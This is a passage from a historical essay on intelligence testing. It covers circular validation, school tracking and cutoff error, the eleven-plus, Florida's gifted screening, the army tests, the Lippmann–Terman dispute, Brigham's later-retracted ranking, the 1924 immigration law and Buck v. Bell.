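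### The charge of circular validation

None of this arithmetic shows that the number measures intelligence. Akbay argues that psychologists never properly established that it does, because they kept checking each test against earlier tests or against the judgments that tests were supposed to improve on. He calls this "degenerate bootstrapping". Bootstrapping means improving a measurement without a correct one to start from, and Akbay accepts that a young science can hardly avoid it. Physicists also started with poor thermometers, but they developed a theory of heat as they improved them and could eventually explain why a reading was wrong. Akbay thinks intelligence testers developed better norms and more consistent scores without such a theory.

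To choose test items, Terman divided the children of each age into those with IQs below 90, from 90 to 109, and 110 or more. He considered an item unsatisfactory unless the high group passed it decidedly more often than the low group. He wrote that an item that met this standard became "immune to theoretical criticisms", because anyone who rejected it would have to reject the whole scale. But the IQs came from the same set of items, so the procedure can show that an item is consistent with the rest but not what they all measure.

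Terman also compared IQs with teachers' ratings of the children's intelligence and found a correlation of 0.48. He took the agreement as support for the scale and blamed most of the serious disagreements on the teachers. Interpreted this way, the comparison seems unable to count against the scale, but Terman had a specific reason for blaming the teachers. The large disagreements mostly concerned children who were old or young for their class, and he argued that teachers were comparing them with classmates instead of with children of their own age. That mistake is plausible, and somebody could check for it without using IQs.

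When Terman and Merrill revised the scale in 1937, they judged the new version by how well it agreed with the old one. Wechsler objected that this agreement mattered only to people who already trusted the old test. He also asked why anyone should check intelligence tests against teachers' opinions if Binet had invented the tests to avoid relying on those opinions. According to Akbay, Wechsler still used the same kinds of evidence to support his own scale.

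Some findings also depended on earlier choices about the items. Girls scored two or three points higher than boys at most ages in 1916. For the 1937 version, Terman and Merrill removed items that seemed less fair to one sex, so a smaller gap on that version would be weak evidence about how boys and girls differ. The bell-shaped spread of scores also depended on an earlier choice. Terman and Merrill admitted that they had to assume a normal distribution to get equal units, and called this "the old problem of lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps".

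Defenders reply that scores also predict things outside the testing room. Akbay quotes the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, who in 1973 described the virtue of psychology as "pragmatic predictiveness". Terman found some early evidence for this. None of his pupils with IQs between 70 and 79 did satisfactory work in the class for their age, while those at 120 or above were almost never in a class below that level. Akbay answers that school examinations resemble intelligence tests and that a person's later occupation depends partly on schooling, so neither is fully independent evidence. He puts the correlation between scores and actual job performance lower.

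The reply seems to me stronger than Akbay allows, but only for some uses.

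## How schools sorted pupils by their scores

The argument that IQ tests are justified because they predict performance is strongest when schools use them to place children in classes. A school needs to know who will cope with next year's lessons, and Terman's early figures suggest that IQ predicted this to some extent. But to place children by score, someone also had to choose which children to test, set a cutoff score and decide what to teach the children below it. Those choices could do harm even if the test predicted well.

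### How a pupil came to the examiner

In the 1910s, American schools mostly tested children who had already fallen behind. Terman wrote in *The Uses of Intelligence Tests* (1916) that between a third and a half of pupils failed to move up at the expected rate, and that 10 to 15% were at least two years behind. Examiners could not see all of these children, so a survey of the Cleveland schools proposed treating any child three or more years behind as a "suspect". Goddard claimed that careful examination would show at least two-thirds of these suspects to be "feeble-minded". *Retarded School Children in Madison Wisconsin* (1917) repeats both the rule and the claim.

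New York had a more elaborate procedure. Its Board of Education officially approved ungraded classes in February 1906 and put Elizabeth Farrell in charge of them. According to the Council for Exceptional Children (2022), no other American city had yet made such a programme one person's sole responsibility. Farrell helped examine the children whom schools proposed for admission or removal, and she assigned pupils to classes. In the examination she described in 1914, the examiners read the child's school record back to kindergarten, gave him a medical and then a mental examination, and took a history of his family and his development.

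Goddard examined the same classes as an outside expert for an inquiry into New York's schools that began in 1911. He concluded that 2% of the city's 750,000 pupils, or 15,000 children, were feeble-minded, and wrote that ignoring such results "would savor strongly of prejudice". Farrell challenged the estimate in *A Study of the School Inquiry Report on Ungraded Classes* (1914). The 2% came from Vineland, where Goddard had tested 2,000 schoolchildren, and he assumed that New York's rate could hardly be lower. In New York, the inquiry had examined 268 children, more than half of whom were already known to be backward.

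Goddard's cutoff also varied. He tested 81 of the more than 22,000 pupils in classes for over-age children who were trying to catch up. He called 29 of them feeble-minded because they were at least four years behind on the scale. He also wrote that many or all of those who were two or three years behind would probably turn out to be feeble-minded later, and counting all of them brings the total to 60. He then settled on 10% as the proportion of feeble-minded pupils in these classes as a whole, and Farrell asked why he had not chosen 5% or 15%.

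Goddard said that the test need not override other evidence about an individual child, but that it could give an accurate percentage for a group. The principle is reasonable, because chance errors tend to cancel out in a large group. But averaging does not correct for an unrepresentative sample or a misplaced cutoff.

One case shows what a school record could add to a test result. Goddard's team tested five high-school pupils chosen by a teacher and classed them all as feeble-minded. When the city superintendent ordered a second examination, only one of them, a boy, was still available. He had passed through nearly every elementary grade in the normal time. In his third term at high school he scored 75 in mathematics, up from 37 in his first, and 83 in physical geography. His marks in English and elocution were poor, which Farrell blamed on ill-fitting false teeth that made his speech indistinct.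 He wanted to be a scientific farmer and reportedly knew a great deal about the soils of Long Island. Farrell was defending a system she helped to run, and this boy's case proves little about the other four, but his school record seems enough to cast doubt on his diagnosis.

### Testing whole classes at once

The Stanford-Binet required a trained examiner to test one child at a time, but a whole class could take a group test on paper. In 1917 and 1918, Oakland, California, tested 6,500 children with the Stanford-Binet and a new test by Arthur Otis, one of Terman's students. The schools used the results at first to choose pupils for special classes and later to build a city-wide system of ability tracks (*Testing in American Schools*, US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992). *Schools as Sorters* (Chapman, 1988), the main history of the movement, attributes the rapid spread of testing partly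 to rising enrolments, a more varied school population and a drive for efficiency.

The army's mass testing of recruits in the First World War further encouraged the use of group tests. By 1920 schools could choose among at least nine group tests, and publishers brought out three more that summer. One company, World Book, had published nearly half a million copies of tests by the autumn. By 1930 Terman's intelligence and achievement tests together were selling about two million copies a year.

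Terman wanted to sort every pupil, not only those who had fallen behind. His *Intelligence Tests and School Reorganization* (1922) proposed that schools large enough to do so run five tracks, for gifted, bright, average, slow and special pupils. The Online Books Page's *More about Lewis M. Terman* lists a National Education Association commission as a co-author of the book, so the plan was not Terman's alone. New York's superintendent, William Ettinger, also expected schools to group pupils by intelligence and attainment and to give each group its own curriculum.

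According to *Testing in American Schools*, a 1925 federal Bureau of Education survey of 215 cities found that schools used group intelligence tests mainly to form classes of similar ability, and achievement tests mainly to supplement teachers' estimates. Related figures for large cities show that 90% of elementary schools and 65% of high schools grouped pupils by ability. Sorting was therefore common, but the figures don't show how often a score decided a child's placement. In Los Angeles, for example, educators soon found serious limitations in the tests and resisted relying on them alone.

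### The rules in Berkeley

Virgil Dickson, another of Terman's students, had directed research for the Oakland schools and ran a testing bureau in neighbouring Berkeley. *The Use of Mental Tests in School Administration* (Dickson, 1922) describes the Berkeley system in enough detail to follow a pupil through it. The system had about 11,000 pupils. It gave 500 group tests in 1919–20 and 6,000 two years later, when examiners also gave 1,500 individual tests.

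A thirteen-year-old who was getting little out of elementary school could move to special classes at a junior high school. His teacher and principal had to recommend the move, a mental test had to show low ability, a parent had to consent, and Dickson himself had to approve. About 300 pupils had made this move by 1922. Dickson insisted that he never meant to place a child on a test result alone, a rule that American law later imposed on special education. He defined four kinds of special class:

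| Class | Pupils | Teaching | Return to a regular class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | Far below normal in tests and schoolwork | Mostly individual, up to 16 pupils, about half the time on manual work | Possible, but not the aim |
| Limited | Slow, but able to make some progress | Only the essentials of the regular course | Usually promoted to the next limited class |
| Opportunity | At least normal ability, but behind through illness, moving house or similar causes | Help with catching up | As soon as the pupil was ready |
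| Accelerated | Ability beyond their grade | A faster or broader course | Not an issue |

A child who was two years behind could belong in any of the first three classes, and his test score affected both his placement and what the school tried to do for him. If his score was normal, the school assumed that something had interrupted his education, so it coached him to return to the regular class. If it was low, the school assumed that he had reached roughly the level he could manage, and it stopped preparing him to return.

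Dickson reported a median IQ of 68 for 336 pupils in atypical classes, so many of them probably scored above Terman's line of 70. Teachers' judgment and school records must also have counted in placing them, as Dickson said they did.

Dickson also had evidence that the tests could help pupils. He followed 261 young children for two years and found that 74 had a mental age above their grade. Of these, 33 were also older than their classmates, which suggested that absence, illness or trouble at home had held them back. A teacher who saw only a big child doing easy work might well have thought him slow. Another 46 children were old for their grade but had mental ages below it, and Dickson concluded that their schools had promoted them because of their age.

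Of 756 first-graders, 650 (86%) progressed as Dickson had expected from their IQs. Teachers offered explanations for 72 of the exceptions, such as absence or "lack of application", and Dickson counted these as successes to reach 95%. This was a mistake, because the teachers explained only the failed predictions, and a teacher can nearly always find that a child worked harder or less hard than expected. Some of the children who did as badly as predicted had probably missed school too. In another group, 57 first-graders had mental ages below six, which Dickson considered too low for the work, but 13 of them were doing average work.

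### Error near the cutoff

Dickson also compared 288 pairs of tests, each pair taken by the same child, usually about a year apart. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90, which he considered evidence of high reliability. It is indeed high, but it leaves a lot of room for error in an individual score. The usual formula for the standard error of a score, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is:

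standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement is 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points. If chance errors follow the normal curve, two independent tests of the same child should differ by more than ten points about 14% of the time. Dickson found such differences in 11.8% of his pairs, so the formula describes his data fairly well.

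Suppose a school sends every child who scores below 70 to a special class. The table shows the chance that a child will be sent there after a single test, given the average score the child would get over many tests (ignoring gains from practice).

| Child's average over many tests | Chance of scoring below 70 on one test |
|---|---|
| 60 | 98% |
| 65 | 85% |
| 70 | 50% |
| 75 | 15% |
| 80 | 2% |

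If the cutoff is 70, a child whose scores average exactly 70 is about equally likely to be placed on either side of it, but a child who averages 60 would get the same placement on almost any day. A test can therefore be good enough for most pupils and still be nearly useless for telling a 68 from a 72.

The school has only one score for each child and does not know the child's average. If it tests every pupil and sends everyone below 70 to the special class, the same assumptions imply that about four in ten of those children would score 70 or more on a second test. This happens because there are many more children just above the line than far below it, so more drop under it on a bad day than rise over it on a good one. The proportion would be smaller among children whom teachers had already picked out as slow, because more of them really would be below the line. Averaging two tests would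 cut the standard error to about 3.4 points, and a school could save money by retesting only the children near the cutoff.

Of the 34 children in Dickson's study whose scores changed by more than ten points, 13 had spoken too little English at their first test, when they were just starting school. Retesting them that week would probably not have revealed the error, because they would have scored just as low. Disputes about children placed by tests in a language they barely knew reached American courts in the 1970s.

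### Selection at eleven in England

England applied a cutoff to far more children. After the Education Act of 1944, most local authorities used an exam taken at about age eleven, the eleven-plus, to decide which children went to academic grammar schools. It usually combined an intelligence test with papers in English and arithmetic. Most of the other children went to secondary modern schools, which were less academic, and a few went to technical schools. In each year from 1956 to 1959, about 20% of thirteen-year-olds were in grammar schools and about 65% were in modern schools, according to figures the education minister gave to Parliament (Hansard, 1959).

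The number of grammar-school places set the cutoff. A local authority with more places could admit children whose marks would have been too low in a neighbouring area, so "passing" did not mean reaching any fixed level of ability.

Historians generally cite *Admission to grammar schools* (Yates and Pidgeon, 1957), a report for the National Foundation for Educational Research, for the estimate that even good selection procedures sent about one child in ten to the wrong kind of school. At that error rate, a quarter of grammar-school places could go to the wrong children. This would happen if the top 20% were admitted and the selection result had a correlation of 0.90 with a perfect measure of which children were best suited to a grammar school, assuming a normal distribution. Out of every hundred children, fifteen would go to a grammar school and belong there, five would get in who did not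 belong, and five who did belong would miss out.

An authority could try to correct such mistakes by asking people who knew the child. Kent, which still has an eleven-plus, uses panels of headteachers to review some borderline cases. But FFT Education Datalab's *What does North Yorkshire tell us about how reliable the 11-plus is* (2017) reports that these panels may do less than one might expect to reduce the shortage of disadvantaged children among those who pass.

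The eleven-plus is often discussed together with Cyril Burt, the psychologist whose work helped make intelligence testing respectable in England. After his death in 1971, critics accused him of inventing data on twins that he had used to argue that intelligence is largely inherited. That dispute has no bearing on how many children the eleven-plus misplaced, because a child near the cutoff faced the same chance error whether or not Burt's twins were real.

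### When a placement makes its own prediction come true

Two nine-year-old boys in Berkeley might both average 70 over many IQ tests, but score 67 and 73 on the test that decides their placement. The boy who scores 67 goes to the atypical class, where he spends half his school time on things like rug weaving and basket making. The other stays in the regular class, and if it teaches him more reading and arithmetic, he will be ahead at twelve. A researcher who then compares their old scores with their schoolwork will find that the boy with the lower IQ did worse, and may count this as evidence that the test works, even though the placement caused the whole difference.

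*The Present Status of The Subnormal Class* (1919) describes special classes that put less emphasis on reading, writing and arithmetic and more on manual occupations and preparation for home life. Goddard thought New York's classes were still too academic. In his report, as Farrell quotes it, he wrote that most experienced teachers considered bookwork "largely wasted" on these pupils and taught it partly because parents insisted. He also proposed separate schools for the lowest group, where teachers would only have to keep the children happy and train them in simple habits. According to *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, Goddard suggested using the Binet-Simon scale to put such children in institutions instead of ordinary schools. Binet had wanted to keep them in the school system and teach them how to learn, which probably gave a wrongly placed child more chance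 to show that he did not belong in a special class.

None of this proves that the boy in the special class would have learned more by staying. A child who can't follow a lesson may get very little from it, and Dickson reported that pupils worked and behaved better once he had separated them. But he did not randomly assign similar children to the two kinds of class, so his impression can't settle the question. Comparing all the pupils in a lower class with all those in a higher one doesn't settle it either, because the two groups differed before they were placed. It is more useful to compare children who scored just above a cutoff with those who scored just below it.

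FFT Education Datalab's *The lucky children who just get into grammar schools* (2015) compared pupils from just over 500 English primary schools. Those who narrowly got into a grammar school did not appear to achieve more than children from the same primary school who narrowly missed, which is evidence against a large academic effect for borderline pupils. FFT Education Datalab warns that causal claims about grammar schools are hard to make, partly because about a fifth of grammar school pupils cross a local authority boundary to get there. Barker's *Grammar Schools* (2012) looked at the eleven-plus era and found no general improvement in opportunity or social mobility from selective schools.

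Evidence from Broward County, Florida, points the other way. Schools there often had too few gifted pupils to fill a class, so they gave the spare places to children with high scores on the district's achievement test. These children made large and lasting gains in reading and mathematics, especially if they were Black or Hispanic, according to the economist Susan Dynarski's summary in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*. The results need not conflict, since an English grammar school and a special classroom in a pupil's own school are different treatments. But both sets of results concern pupils near the top, so they do not show how much a child lost in a class that deliberately taught less reading, where a self-confirming placement would have done the most damage.

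Some possible effects of this sorting would not appear in examination results. New Left Review's *The Learning Revolution* argued that, whatever the 1944 Act intended, children understood the modern school as the place for those who had failed. It did not measure how this affected them, though it seems plausible that telling most eleven-year-olds they had not passed did some harm.

### What happened when a district tested everyone

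Schools that don't use scores usually rely on teachers and parents, who have biases of their own, so test-based placement should be judged against that alternative. The best evidence on this comes from the same Florida district, which changed how it found pupils for gifted classes without changing the required IQ.

Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, studied the change. State law required gifted pupils to have an IQ of at least 130, or 116 if they were still learning English or their family income qualified them for free or cheaper school lunches. Until 2005, a child normally took the IQ test only if a parent or teacher suggested it. Under that system, 28% of gifted third-graders were Black or Hispanic, compared with 60% of all pupils in the district, and thirteen schools had no gifted third-graders.

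In spring 2005 the district began giving every second-grader a non-verbal reasoning test, which took less than an hour in the classroom. Pupils who scored at least 130 could go on to a full IQ test with a psychologist, as could disadvantaged pupils who scored at least 115. Parents and teachers could still refer children as before, and they still had a say in the final decision. Card and Giuliano compared about 40,000 third-graders from the two years before the change with about 38,000 from the two years after it:

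| Pupils | Gifted before | Gifted after | Change in odds, adjusted for trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 5.5% | +45% |
| Low-income or learning English | 1.4% | 4.3% | +174% |
| All other pupils | 5.1% | 6.6% | +11% |
| Black | 1.1% | 2.7% | +74% |
| Hispanic | 2.1% | 5.7% | +118% |
| White | 5.8% | 7.6% | +12% |

The last column adjusts for any rise in the gifted share that was already under way. After that adjustment, the increases for white pupils and for those who were not disadvantaged are small enough to be due to chance. Over the same years, the gifted share in similar schools elsewhere in Florida stayed between 3.5% and 3.7%, so a state-wide change is an unlikely explanation.

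The disadvantaged pupils whom screening added had an average IQ of about 124, roughly the same as those whom parents and teachers would have found anyway, and a fifth of them scored 130 or more. However, they had lower scores on the state's reading and mathematics tests. Teachers and parents had apparently been looking for good schoolwork and had missed able children who didn't produce it. Binet found something similar with eleven-year-old Germaine, as did Dickson with his over-age pupils.

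This is a strong argument for testing everyone. Phi Delta Kappan also concludes that standardised tests identify talented low-income pupils better than referrals do, provided that every child takes them. The study gives less reason to trust the IQ test itself. Card and Giuliano used IQ to decide whom the old system had missed, so they can't show whether the test was fair to each group. They also warn that they studied only one district, and that the non-verbal test and the lower threshold for disadvantaged pupils may both have been important to the result.

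The argument for testing every child also doesn't carry over easily to the special classes of the 1920s. In Florida, a high score on the screening test could lead to a place that many parents wanted, and a child who scored too low on a bad day could still get in through a referral. In a city-wide test for special classes, low scores would have brought more children under suspicion, including many near the cutoff who would have scored above it on another day. Testing everyone reduces the bias in who gets noticed, but it also exposes more children to the test's errors. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends largely on what the school does with the children next.

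The Florida district cut its budget for IQ tests in 2007 and suspended the screening in 2010. By 2011 the share of third-graders in its gifted programme had fallen back to its level before the screening, and according to Dynarski the racial and ethnic gaps were as large as ever.

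## How the scores were used in the army, immigration and sterilisation debates

When a school misjudged a pupil, a parent could complain and a teacher could point to the child's work. From 1913, American psychologists also used intelligence tests to make claims about nations, races and the electorate. The tasks were much like those used in schools, but these claims needed evidence about heredity, schooling and language that nobody had collected.

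### Goddard at Ellis Island

In 1913 Goddard sent assistants to Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York harbour. He wanted to know whether the Binet scale could help the doctors there identify "feeble-minded" arrivals, whom the law already excluded. The assistants tested 35 Jews, 22 Hungarians, 50 Italians and 45 Russians. About four in five scored below a mental age of twelve, the threshold Goddard then used to classify adults as feeble-minded.

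The immigrants Goddard's assistants tested had all travelled steerage, the cheapest class. Doctors had already removed the people they recognised as defective, and the assistants passed over anyone who looked obviously bright. The rest were average immigrants only in the judgment of the people choosing them. When Goddard published the results in 1917, he described the groups as small and highly selected, and he did not offer the figures as rates for whole nationalities. Later writers have often repeated that he found 83% of Jewish immigrants feeble-minded, a figure that refers to 29 people out of 35.

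Goddard doubted the result. He dropped some items that nearly everyone had failed, which lowered the proportion to about half or less, and he thought deprivation a more likely cause than heredity. He still concluded that the average steerage passenger had low intelligence, and he reported with approval that deportations for mental deficiency had risen several-fold in 1913 and 1914. He had no comparison group of poor American adults. The army's tests soon provided one, and its average mental age was only about a year above his cutoff.

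### The army tests

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the army to let psychologists examine its recruits. The army wanted to find possible officers quickly and to identify men who could not manage ordinary duty. By early 1919 the examiners had tested about 1.7 million men.

Men who could read English took Army Alpha, which had eight parts, including arithmetic problems, synonyms and antonyms, and general information. Other men took Army Beta, which had seven parts and required no reading. They traced paths through mazes, counted the cubes in a drawing and added what was missing from a picture. The examiner gave most of the instructions in mime. Each man received a single letter grade, from A to D−.

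These grades made little difference to most recruits. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) reports that some commanders ignored them and others used them to spread high and low scorers evenly between units. The army discharged 0.5% of the men examined, none of them on a test score alone, and sent another 1.25% to labour units or to battalions for men who needed extra preparation.

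Many readers know these tests from *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), in which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described Beta as a frantic ordeal that left most men confused or terrified. Warne and colleagues checked his account against the army's reports and found several errors. Gould quoted a complaint that men at the back of the room could not hear, and attributed it to a camp's chief tester. It came from an officer who did no testing, and it was the only unfavourable report among fourteen from that camp. Gould also wrote that many of the men who took Beta were recent immigrants, but men who had been in the country for less than five years made up only 10–12% of Beta recruits. The short time limits were deliberate, because the psychologists had tried longer ones and found that they made the test too easy to separate the low scorers.

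Gould also claimed that "vast numbers of men" had scored zero on parts of the test because they did not understand the instructions. On average, about 5% of men scored zero on each part. But this figure only partly answers Gould, because it comes from men who could read well enough to take Alpha as well, and he was more worried about other men. However, only 4% of Beta examinees scored below 10 out of 118 on the whole test.

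Warne and colleagues agree with Gould on other points. The examiners told the Beta men almost nothing about why they were taking a test, and some men worked on the floor of a storeroom or mess hall. Camps also used different rules to decide who could read well enough for Alpha. Warne and colleagues think this did little harm to most individual scores, noting that Beta correlated at 0.73 with the Stanford-Binet. But they accept that these problems make comparisons between camps, or between Alpha and Beta, "shaky at best". The scores were still adequate for sorting recruits quickly, but not for ranking nations.

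### An average mental age of thirteen

The army psychologists converted their results into mental ages and got an average of 13.08 years for white draftees. Arnold-Forster, in *Democracy and Expertise in the Lippmann-Terman Controversy*, describes the alarm that followed. Lothrop Stoddard, a historian and white supremacist, put the average American at "about fourteen" and called for rule by a "Neo-Aristocracy". By May 1923 the journalist Walter Lippmann was answering, in *A Defense Of Education*, a scientist who had announced that seventy million Americans had "little or no brains".

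Lippmann (1922) had already attacked the average itself in *Debunking Intelligence Experts*. He called Stoddard's statement as silly as saying that the average mile was three quarters of a mile long, because the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult. The figure of thirteen looked low only because Terman had set the adult level at sixteen, based on 62 people. The army's own report described this group as too small and probably untypical, and recommended the army results as the better norm for adults.

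Terman's *The Great Conspiracy* (1922) answered part of this well. Psychologists had also given the army tests to large groups of schoolchildren, and the average draftee scored lower than the average fourteen-year-old on every test. That comparison does not depend on the 62 people. Lippmann's joke about the mile also oversimplified the issue, because adults and fourteen-year-olds can easily get similar scores on the same test without any contradiction.

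But the comparison does not show that grown men thought like children. Performance on such tasks may simply stop improving at about fourteen. The children were also still at school, while many of the draftees had left early and had not done written exercises for years. According to an article republished by the Disability History Museum, no competent psychologist had ever meant that an adult with a mental age of ten had the judgment and behaviour of a ten-year-old. Terman wrote that psychologists disagreed about the interpretation, and that some wanted to rename the fourteen-year tests "Average Adult", which would have made the same scores less alarming. To argue from the scores that Americans could not govern themselves, Stoddard would have needed evidence that people with such scores made bad political decisions, and the army had never studied that.

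### Lippmann against Terman

Lippmann published six articles in the New Republic in the autumn of 1922, and Terman replied in December. They argued about much more than the average mental age.

Stoddard had treated the 4.5% of soldiers graded A as a count of the nation's talented people. Lippmann pointed out that the psychologists had chosen the number of questions and the time limits so that no more than 5% of an average group could finish. He wrote that the army could have doubled the number of A men by allowing more time. Terman cited an experiment in which 510 men had taken the test with both normal and double time. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.965, and the army's report concluded that extra time would not have materially changed many men's ratings. The correlation is good evidence that speed did not decide who scored highest. But it would be the same if every man had gained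 ten points with the extra time, so it can't show how many would have passed a fixed mark. Lippmann was right that the proportion of A men depended on how the psychologists had built the test.

Lippmann and Terman disagreed less about reliability than their tone suggests. Lippmann observed that coin tosses also produce a bell-shaped curve, so the shape of the scores proved nothing about intelligence. Terman called this "perfectly true and perfectly irrelevant" and noted that children's scores on two occasions usually correlated above 0.80, while two sets of coin tosses would not. Lippmann had already granted that such consistency meant the tests measured some real capacity, but he doubted that it was the capacity to deal with life.

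Lippmann also granted that the tests would probably grade schoolchildren better than ordinary school examinations did. For Terman, this was nearly enough to show that the tests measured intelligence, since a child who hadn't got past the fourth grade after eight or ten years at school was probably less intelligent than one who entered college at sixteen. Lippmann had already argued that a school can't use a pupil's failure as proof of the pupil's limits, because the failure may be the school's. His objection matters most when the school is about to stop teaching the child something, as happened in Berkeley's special classes.

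Terman and Lippmann disagreed mainly about heredity. Terman had found that the correlation between children's IQ and their family's social position fell from 0.43 at ages five to eight to 0.29 at ages twelve to fourteen. He reasoned that if home life shaped intelligence, its influence should build up over the years, so the decline pointed to inheritance. Lippmann answered that home is nearly the whole of a small child's world and a much smaller part of a twelve-year-old's, so its influence might well fade, which also fits the numbers. Lippmann also objected that Terman's tests, which began at about age four, could not separate what a child was born with from four years of upbringing.

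In reply, Terman asked why children from the same nursery could have very different IQs, and why identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did. These were serious questions, and the twin evidence did suggest that heredity contributed to differences between individuals. He then compared Japanese and Portuguese children in California, whose home environments he considered similar, and attributed the gap between their IQs to heredity as well. But he gave no measurements of those homes, and even a strong inherited influence within each group would not show why the two averages differed. In the same mocking reply, he agreed that the tests measured "native ability plus other things", in proportions nobody yet knew. Later arguments about immigration depended above all on denying this.

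Lippmann warned that the tests could become an "engine of cruelty" if people took them as a final judgment on a child. Terman answered that nobody abused them this way, because the rules of the profession forbade it. He was poorly placed to say so because, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman*, he had endorsed a circular that same year calling for a movement "to stem the tide of threatened racial degeneracy".

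The sarcasm of Terman's reply embarrassed some of his colleagues. Arnold-Forster reports that Cattell, whom Terman had cited as an ally, wrote to tell Terman he had exaggerated scientists' agreement about heredity. Lippmann also made mistakes. He wrote as though the army tests had refuted the Binet system, when psychologists had based those tests largely on it.

The Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave a calmer answer in the New Republic in June 1923. He defined intelligence as what the tests test, and compared it to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. On this view, a slow answer was evidence of less intelligence, not an unfair result of the time limit. His definition allowed psychologists to study scores without first agreeing on what intelligence was. It also made the claim that the tests measured intelligence true by definition, so any conclusion about heredity,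 character or fitness to vote needed separate evidence. Under the same definition, two different tests may measure two different things.

### Brigham's ranking and his retraction

That possibility was fatal to the most influential book based on the army data. Brigham (1923), in *A Study of American Intelligence*, set out to compare native-born and immigrant recruits. Carl Brigham was a psychologist at Princeton who had helped to prepare the army tests. He put results from Alpha, Beta and the individual examinations on a single "combined scale", which ran to about 25 points and did not represent years of mental age. White recruits born abroad averaged 12.05, and those he counted as native-born averaged 13.77. Immigrants who had been in the country longer scored higher:

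| Years in the United States | Average on the combined scale |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 11.41 |
| 6–10 | 11.74 |
| 11–15 | 12.47 |
| 16–20 | 13.55 |
| Over 20 | 13.82 |

Immigrant recruits who had lived in America for twenty years scored as well as native-born recruits. An obvious explanation is that they had learned English and become used to American schools, pencils and tests. Yerkes also considered it possible that the less successful immigrants had gone home. Brigham concluded instead that each new wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the one before. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked this inference in *Current History*, as JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters* reported. Deciding between the explanations would have required testing the same immigrants on arrival and again years later, which nobody had done.

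Brigham attributed the supposed decline largely to race. The army had recorded where each man was born, so he estimated how much "Nordic", "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" blood each European country had and divided the scores accordingly. He admitted making these estimates "as a novice in the field of anthropology". He concluded that the Nordic group ranked highest and black Americans lowest, and warned that mixing the groups would lower the nation's intelligence.

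Schooling was a serious rival explanation for the differences in scores between groups. Warne and colleagues report that foreign-born white recruits with a fourth-grade education scored slightly higher than native-born white recruits with the same education, on both Alpha and Beta. Among men with an eighth-grade education, the native-born led on Beta by only 1.9 points out of 118. Brigham rejected such comparisons, arguing that because abler people stay at school longer, matching a poorly schooled group with a well-schooled one compares the best of the first with the worst of the second. That objection would be fair if all the groups had had similar schools available, but his own figures showed that more than half of the black recruits from southern states had not got beyond the third grade. He also wrote that it was impossible to say how much of the northern black recruits' higher scores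 came from schooling, ancestry or abler people moving north.

Yerkes nevertheless recommended the book to lawmakers in his foreword, writing that Brigham "presents not theories or opinions but facts". Horace Mann Bond, a black educator, criticised it in a 1924 review. Facing History's *Challenging Racist Assumptions* quotes his complaint that many such studies had become "funds for propaganda", and his advice that black students should learn every detail of how the tests worked. He did not reject mental measurement altogether.

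In 1930 Brigham withdrew the argument in a journal article and described his own study as "without foundation". Newer research had convinced him that the eight parts of Alpha did not measure one thing, so it was wrong to add them into one score and treat equal totals as equal intelligence. It made even less sense to treat scores on Alpha, Beta and the individual tests as interchangeable. He also concluded that tests in English could not fairly compare people who had grown up with other languages.

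In his 1923 tables, about 58% of the foreign-born recruits had received their score from Beta, compared with about 20% of the native-born. If the conversion to the combined scale made Beta scores even slightly too low, immigrants as a group would look less intelligent than they were, and a larger sample would not have removed this error.

### The Immigration Act of 1924

Congress passed a law in 1924 that sharply reduced immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Gould and others claimed that the army tests played a large part in its passage. In 1983 the psychologists Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein reexamined the record and argued that Gould had misstated it. They reported that Congress had paid almost no attention to intelligence testing, that the Act did not mention it, and that the testing profession had not generally called for such a law.

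The order of events supports part of their case. Brigham described a quota law that was already in force, which Congress had passed in 1921, two years before his book came out. It limited immigration from each nationality to 3% of that nationality's numbers in the 1910 census. The campaign for restriction was older still, so the tests can't have started it.

The scores could still have helped shape the 1924 Act. Brigham complained that the 1910 baseline let in too many "Alpine" immigrants, and he dated the shift in immigration to about 1890. The Act lowered the quota to 2% and moved the baseline to the 1890 census, close to what his argument implied. But people who simply disliked Italians, Poles or Jews wanted the same change, so the match is weak evidence that the scores influenced the law. According to a Wikipedia passage quoted by Observational Epidemiology (2014), the eugenicist Harry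 Laughlin used Brigham's book very effectively in the congressional debates of 1924. Laughlin advised the House immigration committee, and testimony or private briefings could have influenced members who never mentioned test scores on the floor.

Immigration restrictionists used the army scores, which probably made existing prejudice sound more scientific. There is no good evidence that Congress would have voted differently without the scores.

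### Sterilisation

Indiana passed the first American compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, three years before Goddard published his summary of the Binet-Simon scale, so the tests did not start the practice. But institutions could later use the scale to put a number beside the label "feeble-minded". Facing History's *Racism and Intelligence Test Scores* quotes the psychologist Fred Kuhlmann, who wrote in 1924 that intelligence tests "decide the fate of thousands of human beings every year".

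Intelligence test scores were used as evidence in Carrie Buck's sterilisation case. A 1924 Virginia law let the heads of state institutions sterilise inmates whom they judged to have a hereditary mental defect, and officials chose Buck, who was eighteen, to test the law in court. Stanford-Binet results put her mental age at nine and her mother's at seven years and eleven months. Laughlin gave his expert opinion in writing without having met either woman. A social worker testified that Buck's baby, then about seven months old, did not look quite normal, and a eugenics researcher who had briefly examined the child considered her below average.

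In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". His opinion mentions no test score, so it is unclear how much the scores influenced him. On Goddard's scale, a mental age of nine would have made Buck a "moron", not an "imbecile".

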